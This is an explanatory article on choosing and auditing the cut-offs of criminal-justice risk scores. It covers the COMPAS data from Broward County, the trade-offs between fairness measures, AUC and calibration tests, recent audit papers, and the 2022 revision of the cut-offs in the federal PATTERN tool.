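|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% to 47% | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| 8 | 60% to 69% | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.96 |

The last column allows for the surplus reoffenders that Barenstein found in the file, on the assumption that their scores were distributed like those of the other reoffenders. This assumption fits his finding that COMPAS flagged nearly the same share of both groups.

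A cut-off of 5 therefore suits an agency that considers a missed reoffence somewhat worse than a wrong flag, while 8 suits one that considers a wrong flag at least as bad. This supports Chouldechova's objection that 8 does not fit agencies that worry more about missed reoffenders, but under the published cost estimates that she cites, 5 is also too high. The lowest of these estimates, 2.6 to 1, gives a probability cut-off of 28%. In ProPublica's file that means flagging everyone with a score of 2 or more, which is 89% of Black defendants and 72% of white defendants. Few people would accept detention on that scale to prevent rearrests of every kind, many of them for minor offences. A cost ratio makes sense only for a particular offence and a particular consequence of being flagged.

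### The price of equal rates in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked how much public safety an agency would give up by adding a fairness requirement to the cost rule. They measured the value of a rule as the number of violent crimes it prevents minus c times the number of people it detains, where c is the cost of a detention in units of crime prevented. Detaining someone with risk r adds r − c to this total, so the total is highest when the agency detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race, and no one else.

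If the agency must also detain the same share of each group, it does best by detaining the riskiest members of each, which usually means a different cut-off for each group. The proof for equal false positive rates is less obvious. Suppose a rule detains ten people with a 20% risk while releasing twenty people from the same group with a 60% risk. If the agency swapped them, it would release eight people who would not have reoffended and detain eight others who would not have either, so the false positive rate would stay the same. It would detain ten more people in total, but it would hold twelve would-be reoffenders instead of two. Because c is less than 1, the benefit of holding ten more would-be reoffenders outweighs the harm of ten extra detentions. Any rule that detains lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people in the same group can be improved in this way, so the best rule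 must be a cut-off within each group.

The proof holds for this objective, which counts crimes and detentions but gives no weight to how detentions are distributed across groups. Someone who cares about that distribution for its own sake can accept the proof and still reject the single cut-off.

To estimate the trade-off, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data, with arrests for violent crime within two years as the outcome. They fitted their own risk model, which left out race and ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS (AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had scored 5 or higher. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model on 70% of the defendants and testing it on the rest.

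With a single cut-off, the rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The next table shows the estimated cost of removing such differences.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
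| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Each rule detains 300 of 1,000 defendants. The rule that equalises false positive rates detains 42 low-risk people, meaning people who would have gone free under the single cut-off, and frees 42 riskier people in their place.

These figures come from a simulation that treats arrests as a measure of crime and ignores any effect of detention on what people do later. The third row depends heavily on which facts the agency accepts as legitimate grounds for different treatment. If the agency accepted every variable in the model, the requirement would not constrain the rule and the loss would be zero.

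### How equal error rates could harm both groups

In their 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that 25% is the right cut-off for everyone and calculate which cut-offs would equalise false positive rates in Broward at the least cost. They get 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text gives these figures the other way round. That must be a slip, because closing the gap requires a higher cut-off for Black defendants, and they go on to describe the white cut-off as too strict and the Black one as too lenient.) Equal detention rates would require cut-offs of 16% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants.

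At the edges of these ranges, detaining 100 white defendants with a 17% risk prevents 17 violent crimes. If preventing one crime is worth four detentions, that benefit is worth only 68 of the 100 detentions. Releasing 100 Black defendants with a 31% risk avoids 100 detentions but allows 31 crimes, which are as bad as 124 detentions. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that victims usually know their attacker and that most violent crime is between people of the same race. Most of the harm from the extra crimes would therefore fall on Black communities, while white defendants would bear the extra detentions. By this measure, both groups would be better off with the single cut-off.

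The conclusion depends on adding up costs within each group. Black defendants released under the higher cut-off are clearly better off, while other people bear the loss. The conclusion also depends on 25% being the right cut-off for both groups. If detention did more damage in Black communities than the calculation assumes, the higher cut-off might help those communities.

### Equalising error rates with two cut-offs

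In ProPublica's file of Broward County COMPAS decile scores, Black and white defendants have similar error rates whenever the cut-off for Black defendants is two points higher. An agency using COMPAS could therefore bring the two groups' error rates close together by setting separate cut-offs. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Black defendants first.

| Cut-offs (Black, white) | False positive rate | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
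|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.74 | 0.63, 0.50 |
| 6, 4 | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.66, 0.54 |
| 7, 5 | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.69, 0.59 |
| 8, 6 | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.72, 0.64 |

This works because COMPAS ranks people about equally well within each group, so the two ROC curves nearly coincide. Almost any pair of false and true positive rates that is possible for one group is therefore possible for the other, at a different score. If one curve lay well above the other, no pair of useful cut-offs could equalise both rates. The agency would have to worsen its predictions for the better-predicted group, for example by changing some labels at random.

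Even when error rates are equal, the predictive values differ because the groups have different base rates. With cut-offs of 6 for Black defendants and 4 for white defendants, the odds of reoffending among flagged defendants are about 1.8 times the overall odds in each group, but the overall odds are higher for Black defendants. In the corrected file, the positive predictive values would be about 58% for Black defendants and 44% for white defendants, so most flagged white defendants would not have reoffended.

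Compared with a cut-off of 5 for everyone, these two cut-offs remove the flag from the 365 Black defendants who scored 5 and flag the 285 white defendants who scored 4. About 47% of the first group and 39% of the second reoffended. The tool would flag about 20 fewer non-reoffenders and miss about 60 (6%) more reoffenders, partly because it would flag 80 fewer people overall. Total accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, which is small compared with the change in how errors are divided between Black and white defendants.

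An agency could also narrow the gap in false positive rates without closing it. With cut-offs of 6 for Black defendants and 5 for white defendants, the rates are 0.34 and 0.23, a gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 21 at a common cut-off of 5. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that group-specific cut-offs are still the best rule when false positive rates need only be within a set distance of each other. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) generalises theorems of this kind to fairness requirements of any strength and to ideas of fairness that do not aim at equality.

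### Changing labels at random

An agency may have only a "high" or "low" label for each person, perhaps because a company owns the tool. It can still adjust the labels afterwards, which researchers call post-processing. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a method that equalises error rates between groups by changing some people's labels at random, with probabilities that depend on their group and original label. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, adapted the method to account for detention itself preventing some reoffending. They define a false positive as someone labelled "high" who would not have reoffended if released, and they use sex, age, criminal record and charge to estimate what detained people would have done.

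Mishler and colleagues' Broward test covers 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants and starts from ProPublica's cut-off of 5. The data do not record who was released before trial, so they counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released, a rule they call "somewhat arbitrary". They allowed the groups' error rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points and treated both kinds of error as equally bad.

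The best solution changed 9% of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low and 23% of white defendants' low-risk labels to high. The false positive rate fell from 43% to 39% for Black defendants and rose from 24% to 42% for white defendants. The false negative rate rose from 30% to 36% for Black defendants and fell from 53% to 41% for white defendants. The overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. Most of the change in false positives therefore came from flagging more white non-reoffenders, as the rate for Black non-reoffenders fell by only 4 points. Mishler and colleagues present the test as an illustration and draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS, because a few variables may not explain why judges detained some people and released others.

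Random relabelling is crude when the deciles are available, because it is as likely to flag a white defendant who scored 1 as one who scored 4. Lowering the white cut-off to 4 flags the riskiest of the unflagged people instead. In ProPublica's file, 39% of white defendants who scored exactly 4 reoffended, compared with 29% of all those who scored 4 or less.

The method also works poorly when false positives and false negatives are not equally bad, because it can only rearrange two labels and cannot move to a stricter or more lenient cut-off. Mishler and colleagues varied the relative weight of the two errors on data from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Once a false positive was more than 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, the fair rule with the lowest weighted error was close to flagging no one. Once a false negative was more than twice as bad as a false positive,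 that rule was to flag everyone. Flagging no one and flagging everyone both count as fair because they give every group the same error rates.

### Equalising predictive values

An agency that agreed with Northpointe would want to equalise predictive values instead. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out the best cut-offs for this aim and tried them on the Broward data. They used risk estimates from their own model rather than COMPAS scores, and compared white defendants with everyone else. A correct decision earned 1 point and an error lost 1, but in two of their three cases one kind of error lost 10. In those two cases, the worse error scores 11 points less than a correct decision and the other error scores 2 points less, so the cost formula gives a cut-off of 11/13 (0.85) or 2/13 (0.15), depending on which error loses 10.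 Each pair of figures below gives white defendants first.

| Costs | Best single cut-off | Positive predictive values at that cut-off | Cut-offs for equal positive predictive values | Cut-offs for equal negative predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors equally bad | 0.50 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.47 |
| False positives worse | 0.85 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| False negatives worse | 0.15 | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.15 |

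The same model has equal positive predictive values at a cut-off of 0.85 but a gap of 8 points at 0.15. Baumann and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to call a model fair because it passes Northpointe's test, since an agency with different priorities would use a different cut-off and could get the opposite result.

In five of the six pairs, the group with the higher base rate gets the lower cut-off, whereas equal error rates require that group to have the higher one. The COMPAS deciles show the same contrast, since the rule in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that equalises both predictive values gives Black defendants a lower cut-off than the nearest equivalent for white defendants. An agency that uses group-specific cut-offs to make a tool "fair" could therefore raise or lower a group's cut-off, depending on which measure it picks.

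Requiring equal predictive values can also lead to perverse rules. If the target for positive predictive value is above a group's base rate, the agency reaches it by leaving out the least risky people. If the target is below the base rate, the agency has to lower the average risk of the people it flags, and leaving out the riskiest lets it do that while flagging as many people as possible. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a bank with a small group of applicants, 60% of whom would repay a loan. To match the larger group at 56%, the bank lends to everyone in the small group except those most likely to repay. The equivalent at a bail hearing would be to release the most dangerous members of one group and detain the rest. This did not happen in the Broward tests, though Baumann and colleagues note that it would have in the third case if the non-white group had been much smaller.

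To equalise positive and negative predictive values together, an agency generally has to give up simple cut-offs in all groups but one. In the groups without a simple cut-off, some people go free while less risky members of the same group are detained. The loss of accuracy can be small. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, the best such rule for the Broward deciles classifies 65.6% of defendants correctly, compared with 66.3% for a single cut-off. That rule may involve a random draw for white defendants. With more groups, there may be no rule that equalises both values. In the doctoral thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which includes the 2022 results, Baumann (2025) gives the harm that such requirements can do to some subgroups as a reason to question whether they are appropriate.

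### Objections to a single cut-off

The argument that a single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard works only if the scores measure the risk that matters. Suppose the police arrest 60% of Black reoffenders and 50% of white reoffenders. A 30% chance of arrest then corresponds to a 50% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and a 60% chance for a white defendant. An agency that wanted to detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of reoffending would need two arrest cut-offs, 30% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants, to hold everyone to the same standard.

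Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of measurement error perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair risk scores. They respond by predicting violent crime, for which the racial mix of people arrested resembles the mix of offenders that victims report. One study they cite found that white offenders were somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. Predicting violent crime is reasonable for their simulations, but it does not help an agency that uses the COMPAS general scale, which also covers minor offences.

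A single cut-off can also hide discrimination when the scores ignore useful information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more, in a place where 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants carefully into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately, but carelessness could have the same effect. They recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

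Women in Broward reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a single cut-off on the score corresponds to a lower risk for women than for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an agency that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety. The difference between white and Black defendants is much smaller. Among those with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

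Another assumption is that detention does the same harm whoever is detained. Detaining a single parent also harms the children. If that makes detention one and a half times as harmful, a 25% cut-off should rise to 37.5%. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has raised the possibility that detention may do more social harm when the defendant is Black, which could justify a higher cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harms can justify different cut-offs, but this is not an argument for equal error rates, because cut-offs that reflect the harm of detention would equalise false positive rates only by coincidence.

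People can also disagree about the size of the costs, and data on reoffending cannot settle the disagreement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest making errors less harmful, for instance by replacing jail with supervision in the community. This would help people who are wrongly flagged, but if supervision costs much less than jail and prevents nearly as many crimes, it would also lower the best cut-off, and the agency would flag more people.

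### Objections to group-specific cut-offs

With a cut-off of 6 for Black defendants and 4 for white defendants, a white defendant who scores 4 or 5 is flagged but a Black defendant with the same score is not. In ProPublica's file, 526 white and 750 Black defendants have one of those scores. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, because people who are equally likely to reoffend are treated differently.

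Supporters of equal error rates can reply that a single cut-off also treats people unequally, since it flags a larger share of Black non-reoffenders than of white ones. Mishler and colleagues argue that this matters because, if judges rely mainly on the score, equal error rates will tend to produce similar detention rates across races among people who would not have reoffended. Northpointe's 2016 point that a judge cannot know who will reoffend weakens this reply.

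Northpointe's scores can already involve different cut-offs for women and men. The company uses separate norm groups for each, so one decile cut-off can correspond to two different cut-offs on the raw score. Some computer scientists have proposed the same technique for race, replacing each person's score with their rank within their racial group so that a single cut-off would flag an equal share of every group.

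In the United States, the law is a serious obstacle to setting different cut-offs by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected race-specific cut-offs to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel cited university affirmative action as a use of race that had survived such a challenge. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, so a race-specific cut-off would probably be harder to defend now. By contrast, Wisconsin's supreme court accepted COMPAS's use of sex in the Loomis case, although it did not decide whether this violated equal protection.

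## Measures that avoid a single cut-off, and audits across many

American law makes race-specific cut-offs hard to defend, so most agencies will apply one cut-off to everyone. A critic can always object that a fairness audit at a different cut-off would have given a different result. Some researchers avoid this problem by evaluating the score itself with measures that combine every cut-off or use none. Others repeat the audit at many cut-offs.

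### How an ROC curve combines every cut-off

Each cut-off gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate, which can be plotted as a point with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For Black defendants in the Broward data, a cut-off of 10 is at (0.03, 0.12), a cut-off of 9 is at (0.10, 0.26), and a cut-off of 1, which flags everyone, is at (1, 1). Flagging no one gives (0, 0). Straight lines from (0, 0) through the points for all the cut-offs form the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve for a tool that ranked people at random would follow the diagonal, and the curve for a perfect tool would run up the left side and along the top.

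The AUC is the area under this curve. For Black defendants, lowering the cut-off from 6 to 5 raises the false positive rate from 0.34 to 0.45. The curve's average height over that strip is 0.675, so the strip adds 0.11 × 0.675, or 0.074, to the area. The ten strips add up to 0.69 for Black defendants, and the total is the same for white defendants.

Northpointe's 2016 critique reported AUCs of 0.692 for Black defendants and 0.693 for white defendants, a result the company called "accuracy equity". Its test of the difference gave p = 0.924, meaning that if the true AUCs were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large 92% of the time. This does not prove the AUCs are equal, but with this many defendants the 95% margin of error on the difference is only about 0.03.

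ProPublica was right that the company's smoothed graph hid differences between the two groups' curves. The unsmoothed curves cross. At a false positive rate of 0.10, COMPAS flags 26% of Black reoffenders and about 31% of white ones (interpolated between two cut-offs). At a false positive rate of 0.68, it flags 89% of Black reoffenders and about 87% of white ones. These differences cancel out in the area under the curves, and none is much larger than 5 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gaps in error rates.

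### Why equal AUCs allow unequal error rates

The two groups have nearly the same ROC curve, but a shared cut-off puts them at different places on it, which creates the gaps in their error rates. At a shared cut-off of 5, their false positive rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. Setting the groups' cut-offs two score points apart therefore brings their error rates close together.

A group's AUC does not show whether all of its scores have been shifted up or down, because it compares reoffenders only with non-reoffenders of the same group. Suppose Northpointe added two points to every Black defendant's score and let the scale run to 12. The order of Black defendants would not change, so their AUC would still be 0.69, but their false positive rate at a cut-off of 5 would rise from 0.45 to 0.68.

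### Comparing reoffenders in one group with non-reoffenders in the other

An official with 20 places on a programme ranks everyone together, whatever their race. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, therefore proposed a cross-group AUC, or xAUC. For groups g and h, it is

xAUC(g, h) = P(score of a random reoffender from g > score of a random non-reoffender from h)

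(The paper treats not reoffending as the positive outcome, so its scores run the other way. The figures here follow the usual direction, in which a high score means high risk.)

Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression instead of using the COMPAS deciles. Their data covered 6,167 Broward defendants and included age and prior arrests. In each of 50 random splits, they tested the model on the 30% of defendants held back from training. The table gives their results beside the same measure for the COMPAS deciles, calculated from the error rates at all ten cut-offs.

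| Reoffender | Non-reoffender | Kallus and Zhou's model (standard error) | COMPAS deciles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 (0.011) | 0.69 |
| White | White | 0.701 (0.018) | 0.69 |
| Black | White | 0.813 (0.018) | 0.82 |
| White | Black | 0.604 (0.023) | 0.54 |

By decile score, a white reoffender ranks as higher risk than a Black non-reoffender only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while a Black reoffender ranks as higher risk than a white non-reoffender 82% of the time. In one split of the model's data, 15 white reoffenders received lower risk scores than nearly all the Black non-reoffenders.

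The outcome was probably reoffending of any kind, although the paper describes it as violent reoffending. The model's mean squared error was about 0.21 in both groups. If 21% of a group had a violent arrest, giving everyone in it a risk of 21% would produce an error of only 0.17, and a well-calibrated model should have an even lower error.

Kallus and Zhou also examined which defendants account for the disparity. When each group's non-reoffenders were paired with all reoffenders, the model correctly ranked the reoffender as higher risk in 70% of pairs for Black non-reoffenders and 78% for white ones. When each group's reoffenders were paired with all non-reoffenders, it did so in 77% of pairs for Black reoffenders and 64% for white ones. The gap is wider among reoffenders, so the largest effect is that white reoffenders are more likely than Black reoffenders to be ranked below people who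 did not reoffend.

The infra-marginality argument applies here as much as to error rates. In the perfectly calibrated three-value example, the within-group AUCs are 0.74 and 0.72. The cross-group AUCs are 0.87 for group A's reoffenders against group B's non-reoffenders and 0.55 for the other way round. That gap is wider than the one in the Broward data, although the tool's only flaw is incomplete information. A large cross-group gap shows how a shared ranking will affect two groups, but it does not show that the score is badly built.

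Kallus and Zhou accept that calling the gap unfair assumes that a random non-reoffender from each group should face a similar risk of a wrong ranking. They are also unsure that anyone should adjust scores to remove the gap. When they adjusted the scores of Black defendants to do so, both cross-group AUCs became 0.72 and the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But the original scores were well calibrated in both groups, and after the adjustment the same score would no longer mean the same risk for Black and white defendants.

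### Calibration tests and fairness without decisions

Neither kind of AUC measures whether the scores match the actual level of risk. Calibration tests measure this, usually by sorting people into bins by predicted risk, comparing the prediction in each bin with the share who reoffended, and averaging the differences. Because COMPAS deciles are ranks, a test of them can only show whether the two groups reoffended at the same rate at each score. Flores and colleagues considered this the right test of bias, and in 2016 they concluded that COMPAS passed it on the Broward data.

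Risk scores tend to look worse calibrated for small groups than for large ones, even when they are not. In ProPublica's file, 64 white defendants and 286 Black defendants scored 10. If everyone with that score had a true risk of 75%, the observed reoffending rate would differ from 75% by about 4 percentage points on average for the white defendants and 2 for the Black defendants. An auditor who averaged such differences would wrongly conclude that the tool was less well calibrated for white people. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, reduced this bias by combining an existing correction with a search for the right number of bins, each holding at least ten people.

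They also argue most fully for judging a score separately from any decision based on it. In their view, a risk score is meant to estimate people's true risk, so it is fair if it is about equally informative for every group. This requires both similar calibration across groups and a similar ability to separate reoffenders from non-reoffenders. A tool that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing people in the same group. If a tool instead gave every non-reoffender 0.49 and every reoffender 0.51, it would separate them perfectly but misstate everyone's risk.

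Petersen and colleagues leave out cut-offs for several reasons. An agency may not have chosen one yet, or may change it later. Any measure taken at a cut-off reflects a judgment about which errors are worse. An official may also read the score without following a fixed rule, as Wisconsin judges do with COMPAS.

The obvious reply, which ProPublica's Jeff Larson made in 2016, is that people are detained because of decisions, not scores. An example in Petersen and colleagues' paper supports him. Two equally large groups have base rates of two thirds and one third, perfectly calibrated scores, and identical AUCs. Yet changing the cut-off moves each group's share of the flagged people far from its share of the people who later have the outcome.

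The same thing happens in Broward. Black defendants make up 66% of the Black and white reoffenders in ProPublica's file. They make up 65% of the people flagged at a cut-off of 2, 72% at 5, 79% at 8 and 82% at 10. For this reason, Petersen and colleagues warn against allocating scarce resources directly by predicted risk, even when the score is fair by their standard.

The AUC also gives weight to cut-offs nobody would choose, which makes it a weaker guide to decisions. For white defendants in Broward, nearly half of the area under the curve lies between flagging everyone and a cut-off of 2. Where only part of the scale matters, Petersen and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, which measures the area over that part alone.

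Score-level tests can identify a defective tool, such as one that separates Black defendants by risk but gives every white defendant the same score. They cannot show whether a particular use of a sound tool is fair. An auditor has to examine decisions to judge that, and the simplest way to avoid depending on one cut-off is to repeat the calculation at every cut-off. For COMPAS, this produces only ten rows of results per group. For a tool that gives probabilities, the auditor has to choose a range of cut-offs and the spacing between them.

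### Three audit papers from 2026

Recent auditing studies differ widely in how much they vary the cut-off. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) use the COMPAS deciles from ProPublica's file and fix the cut-off at 5. They ask whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor set in advance, because a statistically detectable gap can still be too small to matter.

In their main test, Tang and colleagues compared positive predictive values, which at a cut-off of 5 are 3.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants. They calculated with 90% confidence that the true gap is at least 2.51 points. An auditor would therefore declare a violation if the tolerated gap were 1 point, but not if it were 3.

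That lower bound is too high, because the calculation treats the white defendants' predictive value as known exactly, although it comes from only 854 flagged people, compared with 2,174 flagged Black defendants. Allowing for sampling error in both groups reduces the bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 points at 95%, so at 95% the data don't rule out a gap within even the 1-point tolerance. The surplus reoffenders in ProPublica's file, however, make the bound too low. With Barenstein's corrected figures, the original method gives a bound of about 4.5 points instead of 2.51, so the gap exceeds the 3-point tolerance as well.

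A tolerance makes an audit's standard explicit, but the result still depends on the cut-off the auditor tests. At a cut-off of 4 in the uncorrected file, the gap is 6 points and the 90% bound, allowing for error in both groups, is about 3.7, so an auditor with a 3-point tolerance would declare a violation. At a cut-off of 8, the gap is about 1 point, which is too small to establish that any gap exists.

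Tang and colleagues also looked at smaller groups, again at a cut-off of 5. For Black men under 25, the positive predictive value was at least 8 points above that of white defendants. For white women under 25, it was at least 15 points below the average for everyone flagged. They offer more sensitive screening tests to search for such problems, but these raise more false alarms than the formal test. They simulated audits of 26 groups that were all exactly at the tolerance, so none was in breach. The formal test wrongly found a breach in at least one group in 5% of the audits, and the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%.

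*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) addresses the problem of small groups in intersectional fairness, which means fairness to groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as young Black women. The paper uses COMPAS data, but its own models, rather than COMPAS scores, predict two-year reoffending for 4,966 Black and white defendants, half of whom reoffended. It also covers data on income and credit. The default cut-off is a 50% risk, and the paper does not test a decile cut-off of 5.

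Combining race, sex and three age bands gives 35 overlapping subgroups. At the default cut-off, an ordinary model's true positive rate in about 27 of them differed significantly from its rate for everyone else. The paper's training method mainly penalises gaps larger than chance can explain. In the main COMPAS comparison, it reduced the average excess beyond chance from 0.129 to 0.051, with a modest loss in predictive quality.

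The paper then repeats the training and the audit at nine cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 on three of the datasets. On COMPAS, the excess fell by 0.005 to 0.131 at every cut-off from 0.2 upwards, and the paper concludes that the benefit persists across meaningful cut-offs. But the retrained COMPAS models classified 63% of people correctly at a cut-off of 0.5 and only 50% to 54% at the others, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Much of the apparent gain away from 0.5 probably comes from flagging almost everyone or almost no one, which automatically makes error rates equal.

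*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tests how accurately face-recognition models classify whether two photographs show the same person. It uses no COMPAS or other crime data, and it groups people by the first letter of their names rather than by demographics. Alsayed built an index of how far accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates disagree about which groups fare worse, with 0 meaning complete agreement. Across five similarity cut-offs from 0.20 to 0.28, the index moved only from 1.14 to 1.10 for one model and ranged from 1.05 to 0.99 for a second. Alsayed concludes that the measures conflict whatever the cut-off.

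The evidence for this is weak. In the paper's example, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst, so the measures agree. The formula as printed still gives an index of 0.91, because it ranks groups from low to high on every measure, even though high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers reduces the index to 0.02. Fairness measures can conflict, as the COMPAS dispute showed, but this index may largely reflect whether a high value is good or bad on each measure.

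### What an audit should report

An audit should first state the agency's cut-off, why the agency chose it, and what happens to the people flagged. If the reason is a cost ratio, stating it lets readers compare it with the ratio the cut-off implies. The agency should set the cut-off and any tolerance before seeing the results, so that it cannot pick a cut-off just for passing a test such as the four-fifths rule.

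The audit should then give each group's error rates, predictive values and selection rates at every possible cut-off, along with the number of people each figure is based on. Readers who disagree with the agency about how to weigh the different errors can then look up the results at the cut-off they prefer. The report should include both the gap and the ratio between groups, since they often move in opposite directions as the cut-off changes. Petersen and colleagues would instead print a separate confidence interval for each group and leave the comparison to the reader. The report should include those intervals and also one for the gap itself, because two groups' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

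For small subgroups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the raw gap, its confidence interval, the number of people, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. In the paper's simulations, a test detected a true gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 relevant members and in about 95% when it had 120. A non-significant result in a tiny subgroup therefore does not settle whether a gap exists, and the auditor may need to collect more data or examine how the agency makes its decisions.

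Finally, the audit should state the range of cut-offs over which each finding holds. For the Broward data in ProPublica's original file, such a statement could look like this (the limits of 15 points and 2 are only examples):

| Finding | Cut-offs at which it holds |
|---|---|
| The false positive rate is higher for Black defendants | 2 to 10 |
| The false positive gap is at least 15 percentage points | 2 to 7 |
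| The false positive ratio is at least 2 | 6 to 10 |
| Positive predictive values are equal within sampling error | 5 to 10 (but not at 5 in the corrected file) |
| The share of people not flagged meets the four-fifths rule | 8 to 10 |

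## The 2022 change to the US federal prison tool's cut-offs

Researchers tested different cut-offs on the Broward scores retrospectively, years after the bail hearings. In April 2022 the US Attorney General changed a cut-off that applies to everyone in federal prison, partly to reduce racial disparities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) describes the decision and its projected effects.

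### How PATTERN works

The First Step Act, passed in December 2018, required the Department of Justice to assess the risk of every federal prisoner and to reward those who take part in rehabilitation. The department created PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to do the assessments. It has a general scale and a violent scale, each with separate versions for men and women. The general scale predicts any return to federal custody or rearrest within three years of release, excluding most traffic offences. The violent scale predicts rearrest for a violent offence in the same period.

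Unlike COMPAS, PATTERN has published weights. On the men's general scale, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age and a man over 60 gets none. Criminal history can add as many as 40 points, and completing programmes can take off as many as 12. Totals can run from −22 to 109. The cut-offs apply directly to these points, so no norm group is involved.

The score places each prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high band. If the two scales give different bands, the higher one counts. The line between low and medium matters most, because it affects how fast prisoners earn "time credits" and whether they can use them. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those in the minimum and low bands earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments.

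Prisoners in the two lower bands can put their credits towards an earlier move to supervised release or to prerelease custody, such as a halfway house or home confinement. Those in the medium and high bands ordinarily cannot, although they may petition the warden for an exception, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland noted in *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025). Some convictions rule out these benefits whatever the score. Only 57% of the men released in the 2019 fiscal year would have been eligible, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). (The institute is the department's research agency and must review PATTERN every year.)

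### Where the old line came from

Developers had described the old cut-offs as multiples of the overall reoffending rate. The high band started at 1.66 times that rate in the first version and 1.50 times in the next, but the share of prisoners in each band stayed about the same. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) concluded that the shares had apparently determined the multiples.

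The institute's consultants had also found coding errors in the data behind the second version, and they recalculated the points to produce version 1.3. They then chose cut-offs that kept the share of prisoners in each risk category, and each category's reoffending rate, as close as possible to the previous figures. They did not base the line between low and medium on any stated view of how bad each kind of classification error is.

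### The decision of April 2022

The Attorney General adopted the version 1.3 points but changed the bands on the general scales. The U.S. Department of Justice said it aimed to let more eligible prisoners earn credits and earn them faster, help reduce racial and ethnic disparities in the bands, and keep the bands consistent with public safety.

| Band | Men, old | Men, new | Women, old | Women, new |
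|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | −22 to 5 | −27 to 10 | −27 to 7 |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 | 11 to 34 | 8 to 38 |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 | 35 to 51 | 39 to 52 |
| High | 45 to 109 | 55 to 109 | 52 to 102 | 53 to 102 |

For men, the cut-off for being classed as medium or high risk rose from 33 to 40. A man's score falls by the same seven points when he turns 41 and moves into the next age bracket. The minimum-risk band shrank, but this did not affect credits because the rules treat minimum and low risk the same.

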